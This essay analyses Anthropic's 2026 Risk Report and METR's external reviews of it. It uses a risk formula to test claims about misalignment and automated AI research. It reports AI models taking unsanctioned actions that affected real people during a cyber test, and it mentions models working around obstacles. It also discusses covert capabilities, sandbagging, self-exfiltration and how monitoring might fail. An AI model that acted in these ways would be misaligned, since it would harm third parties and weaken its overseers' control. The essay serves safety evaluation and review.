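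Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations would cause and that its controls would not prevent. That is residual risk by another name. It divides the total into three parts:

**total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment**

Covered risk arises by accident and follows one of eight listed pathways. In two, the model undermines safety research by holding back effort or by targeted interference. In two more, it plants flaws in code or corrupts training data to help a later model. It might also copy itself out of the company, or run inside the company without authorization. The last two concern harm at other AI developers and in major governments. Uncovered risk is whatever the list leaves out. Engineered misalignment occurs when a human or AI corrupts a model on purpose.

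The covered part has three terms:

**covered risk = known misalignment + unknown severe pervasive misalignment + unknown severe context-dependent misalignment**

In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the definitions, misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists, and *severe* if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. *Pervasive* misalignment affects the model in such a broad range of situations that it should show up in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears in conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly miss it.

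Each of the three terms is a product:

**term = probability that this misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that the controls do not prevent**

The first two factors give the inherent risk, and the third is the chance that the controls fail. The formula is nearly the same as R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ, with types of misalignment in place of harm scenarios. Mowshowitz accepts that the equations are true by definition but doubts they are useful, since nobody can measure the factors. They do help a reader match each of Anthropic's eight claims to the quantity it is supposed to support.

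| Claim | Part of the formula it supports | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models lack strong covert capabilities | None directly, but most of the others rely on it | "Unlikely" to have them |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Harm from known misalignment | "Low" |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is rare | Probability of pervasive misalignment | "Very unlikely" |
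| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Probability and harm, taken together | "Low," with less confidence than Claim 3 |
| 5. Controls would stop harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Unprevented fraction for both types | "Likely" |
| 6. Controls would stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Unprevented fraction for that type | "Somewhat likely" |
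| 7. The eight pathways are enough | Uncovered risk | "Sufficient" |
| 8. Engineered misalignment poses little risk | Engineered risk | "Low" |

In the table, Claim 3 covers how likely unknown pervasive misalignment is and Claim 6 covers how well the controls would work against it, but no claim covers how much harm it would do. That is acceptable if Anthropic assumes a full catastrophe and multiplies by the other two factors, and a reviewer should check whether it does.

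Anthropic spends about nine pages on Claim 1, about two on Claim 7, and less than a page each on Claims 6 and 8. Short arguments can be good, but Claims 7 and 8 are the only support for two of the three parts of the total.

### Where the claims are weakest

In its argument for Claim 5, Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible harm separately. For reversible harm, it expects that a model would have to make many attempts, that many of them would occur where monitoring is running, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the rest. If each of these four steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the controls would prevent the harm about 66% of the time, which only just fits the word "likely."

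Mowshowitz doubts the third step in particular. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misconduct, such as models working around obstacles to finish a task. A dangerous attempt would get the model stopped only if somebody recognized it as different from the misconduct Anthropic tolerates. For irreversible harm, Anthropic narrows the question to a model copying itself out or running without authorization, and expects to catch both before they do damage. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. The category does deserve more evidence than it gets, because repeated chances to catch a model don't help if its first success can't be undone.

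Claim 7 has its own problem because Anthropic wrote the list of eight pathways and designed its defenses with that list in mind. Good defenses on all eight are therefore weak evidence about a ninth. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a model on its training data, and suggests that the list would be a better test if the defenses had been built without it. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the models were pursuing their assigned tasks, and some of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect. A report that covers deliberate interference with safety research but excludes honest mistakes could easily miss such harm.

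Anthropic also relies too heavily on the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. This misalignment would be narrow by Anthropic's definition, yet it would appear when it could do the most harm.

### One claim behind two factors

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic depends on. Anthropic tested whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, keep relevant facts out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and act selectively. The models did badly on these tests, and Anthropic concluded that strong covert capabilities are unlikely.

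This conclusion supports two factors. Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment, and a model without covert capabilities could not have hidden it, so such misalignment is probably rare. Such a model also couldn't cause harm unnoticed, so the controls would probably catch it. In the April report, Anthropic likewise listed its tests of covert capabilities as evidence both that the model would not attempt harm and that an attempt would fail.

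If Claim 1 is false, unknown pervasive misalignment is more likely and the controls prevent less of the harm. As an invented example, suppose that without covert capabilities there is a 1% chance of such misalignment and the controls would fail to prevent 40% of the harm, and that with strong covert capabilities these figures are 10% and 95%. Treating any harm that gets through as one full catastrophe gives a risk of 0.4% if Claim 1 is true and 9.5% if it is false, almost 24 times as much.

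| Chance that Claim 1 is false | Risk | Share of the risk that comes from Claim 1 being false | Risk if someone averages each factor separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 0% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 0.49% | 19% | 0.44% |
| 5% | 0.86% | 56% | 0.62% |
| 10% | 1.31% | 73% | 0.86% |
| 25% | 2.68% | 89% | 1.75% |

The last column shows an easy mistake to make with this kind of formula. An analyst who is 90% sure of Claim 1 might adjust each factor separately for the doubt, raising the chance of misalignment from 1% to 1.9% and the unprevented fraction from 40% to 45.5%. The product, 0.86%, is about a third too low because both factors are higher if Claim 1 is false.

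The formula gives the right answer if the analyst estimates the last factor assuming that the misalignment has occurred. In the example, a model has a 10% prior chance of strong covert capabilities. That chance rises to 53% if the model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody noticed, because the most likely reason nobody noticed is that the model hid it. The unprevented fraction is then 69%, and 1.9% × 69% gives the correct 1.31%.

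This correction is larger because Anthropic defines pervasive misalignment as the type that testing should reveal, so a case that stays unknown is probably one the model is hiding. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Claim 6 more bluntly, arguing that Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated misalignment it didn't detect. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely," which suggests that it partly recognized this problem. Its stronger argument, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, also depends on Claim 1.

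Some of Anthropic's protections would still work if Claim 1 were false. Technical limits on what a model can access don't depend on anyone noticing its intentions, and checking training tasks before training starts doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic also examined its recent models with interpretability tools, which study a model's internal activity instead of its behavior, though in April it described that work as limited. An analyst who wanted to rely less on Claim 1 would start by estimating how low the risk would be based on these types of evidence alone.

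Tests of covert capabilities are also vulnerable to sandbagging, since a model that was good at deceiving testers could use that skill to hide it. Anthropic considers this unlikely at present.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concedes much of this. The first four limitations it lists are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that models might recognize tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. According to thezvi, Anthropic also acknowledges in its discussion of future models that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

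But these concessions come after the argument and don't change the ratings in it. Anthropic concludes from its combined claims that covered risk is "very low," then raises its overall rating to "low" because its uncertainty has increased. The Next Web quotes the report as judging that the arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, so the increase doesn't reflect a new finding about the models.

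That distinction doesn't fit Anthropic's definition of risk as expected harm, which is an average over everything that might be true, including the possibility that the argument is wrong. In the invented example, a 10% doubt about Claim 1 more than triples the expected harm, even though the most likely value is still 0.4%. If a doubt of that size is justified, the arguments no longer support the lower rating. Anthropic chose the right rating, but it described the choice as a precaution when its formula requires it.

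The total could not have been "very low" for a simpler reason. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low," and that risk is one of three that add up to the total. The total must therefore be at least "low," even if the other two are zero. Mowshowitz also noticed this. Either Anthropic uses "low" loosely there, or it had already ruled out the rating that it said its arguments supported.

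In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Seven weeks later, the Risk Report rated the misalignment risk "low." The mismatch within the system card is a minor error, but it suggests that the boundary between the two levels is not well defined.

The August rating also came before Anthropic had studied a relevant incident. On August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cyber test, and Anthropic published the Risk Report ten days later without having reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, describes a test in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard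 practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in general release. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

That is about one run in five, under conditions chosen to test attack skills. The result bears directly on Claim 2, that known misalignment does little expected harm, and a careful reader would have treated that claim as provisional until October. The result doesn't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary work, or that the harm was close to catastrophic.

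### Automated research and METR's objection

The other section METR reviewed covers models that speed up research, especially AI research. If people keep control, faster research could suddenly shift power within or between countries, and if they lose control, it could produce dangerous AI systems before anyone is ready to contain them.

In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low." It devoted about five pages to the subject, compared with about 45 for sabotage. It mainly argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate research completely. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen additional material that Anthropic has not published, and it used some material that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review.

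METR's finding doesn't mean that the risk was high, only that Anthropic had not shown it to be very low.

Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the section. In May, METR (2026) published its original review with an updated one that accounted for the planned changes, and promised to write another if the public version differed significantly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low." The original February rating was "very low," so Anthropic had probably raised it in the meantime, though the commentary doesn't mention a change.

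By August, the inability argument was weaker. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, so they no longer showed how far a model was from replacing researchers. On one measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's research staff, thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Mythos Preview scored higher than the newer Mythos 5, which suggests that the measure is noisy or captures something other than general ability.

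Anthropic therefore relied more on what was happening inside the company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its AI research, but had not yet doubled its pace. The company's policy requires a stronger response once AI doubles the earlier rate of progress.

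Such a speed-up is difficult to measure because staff may write code much faster but wait just as long for experiments to finish. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.36 times as fast. If coding originally took less than half the time, no improvement in coding alone could double the overall speed. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had reached a doubling if they divided up the work differently.

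In November, METR assessed the August section in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The two halves of that verdict are compatible. The threshold describes what the models can do and is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low, either because the speed-up is recent or because people still direct the work. But the disagreement has practical consequences, because a company that doesn't think its models have crossed a threshold has no reason to begin the preparations tied to it. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, the cautious course is to act as if the model has crossed it, as OpenAI does when it cannot rule out a capability.

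### How much access the reviewers had

METR did its reviews on very different terms, and the terms affect what each verdict is worth.

Anthropic had tried out the arrangement with a pilot risk report in the summer of 2025. It gave METR and an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, all the text redacted from the public version and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR then reviewed a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, first in the version of February 11, 2026 and again after Anthropic revised it. It published both reviews, along with an account of how they differ (METR, 2026). In the first review, METR drew on passages missing from the public report and on its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete (METR, 2026).

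The October review of the August misalignment section was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

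For the November review, METR had much deeper access, including a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's published reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

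| Section reviewed | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some unpublished material | Not comparable in detail with the later terms | The report doesn't adequately support "very low" |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; did neither | Risk is low, with questions about the method |
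| Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence from the companion assessment | Risk is low; the models may have crossed the warning threshold |

The October review was based only on Anthropic's own report, so it contained few secrets to redact, and its lack of redactions is less reassuring than it looks. The November conclusions rest on much better evidence, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence is open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to combine it.

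A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence if the reviewer would have noticed an error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rating is too low, and that an outside reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting this from the report alone, or a 70% chance with deep access. If the reviewer agrees with the rating, the chance that it is too low falls to 15% with the report alone and to 7% with deep access. These figures assume that the reviewer is willing to disagree. METR showed this willingness in its review of the February section, which makes its later agreement more informative.

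Preparing for outside review can also uncover incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in, from January, when staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that their first search had missed.

Anthropic also used Claude as a reviewer, giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or wrongly redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest. It also raised a useful concern that Anthropic may have trained its models on material too close to its alignment tests. But the review is weak as independent evidence because Mythos 5 was one of the two models under assessment. If Claim 1 is false, the review could fail together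 with the other evidence.

### Checks to reuse on another developer's case

Few safety cases include a formula, but a reviewer can write one and apply the same tests. Most of these tests take an afternoon and require no special access.

1. **Match every claim to a quantity.** Write the total as a sum of products and put each claim beside the factor it supports. If a factor has no claim beside it, ask the developer what value it assumed.
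2. **Remove one claim at a time.** Suppose it is false and re-estimate everything that relied on it. If two factors move, the developer should estimate them together, and should say how likely the claim is to be wrong.
3. **Read each factor as coming after the ones before it.** The chance that controls work against a misaligned model should assume a model that has already passed the alignment tests.
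4. **Add up the words.** If a developer rates any part of a sum as "low," the total can't be "very low." Several parts rated "low" may add up to something worse.
5. **Compare scopes before comparing ratings.** Check whether the developer has changed the list of harms, models or pathways since its last report, or reworded a capability threshold. Then ask what the old rating would have been under the new scope.
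6. **Separate controls that act from controls that measure.** If the listed measures only track what the model can do, the developer is making an inability argument and needs a margin of safety.
7. **Find out what the tests covered.** A result for one component of a monitoring system isn't a failure rate for the system, and a check that nobody has measured should get little credit.
8. **Look for evidence that arrived too late.** List the incidents that the developer knew about on the day of publication but had not yet analyzed, and treat the claims they affect as provisional.
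9. **Read the reviewer's terms before the reviewer's verdict.** Find out what the reviewer saw, whether the developer could block publication, and whether the conclusion depends on evidence that the public cannot see. If it does, ask for a second reviewer with the same access, chosen by someone other than the developer.
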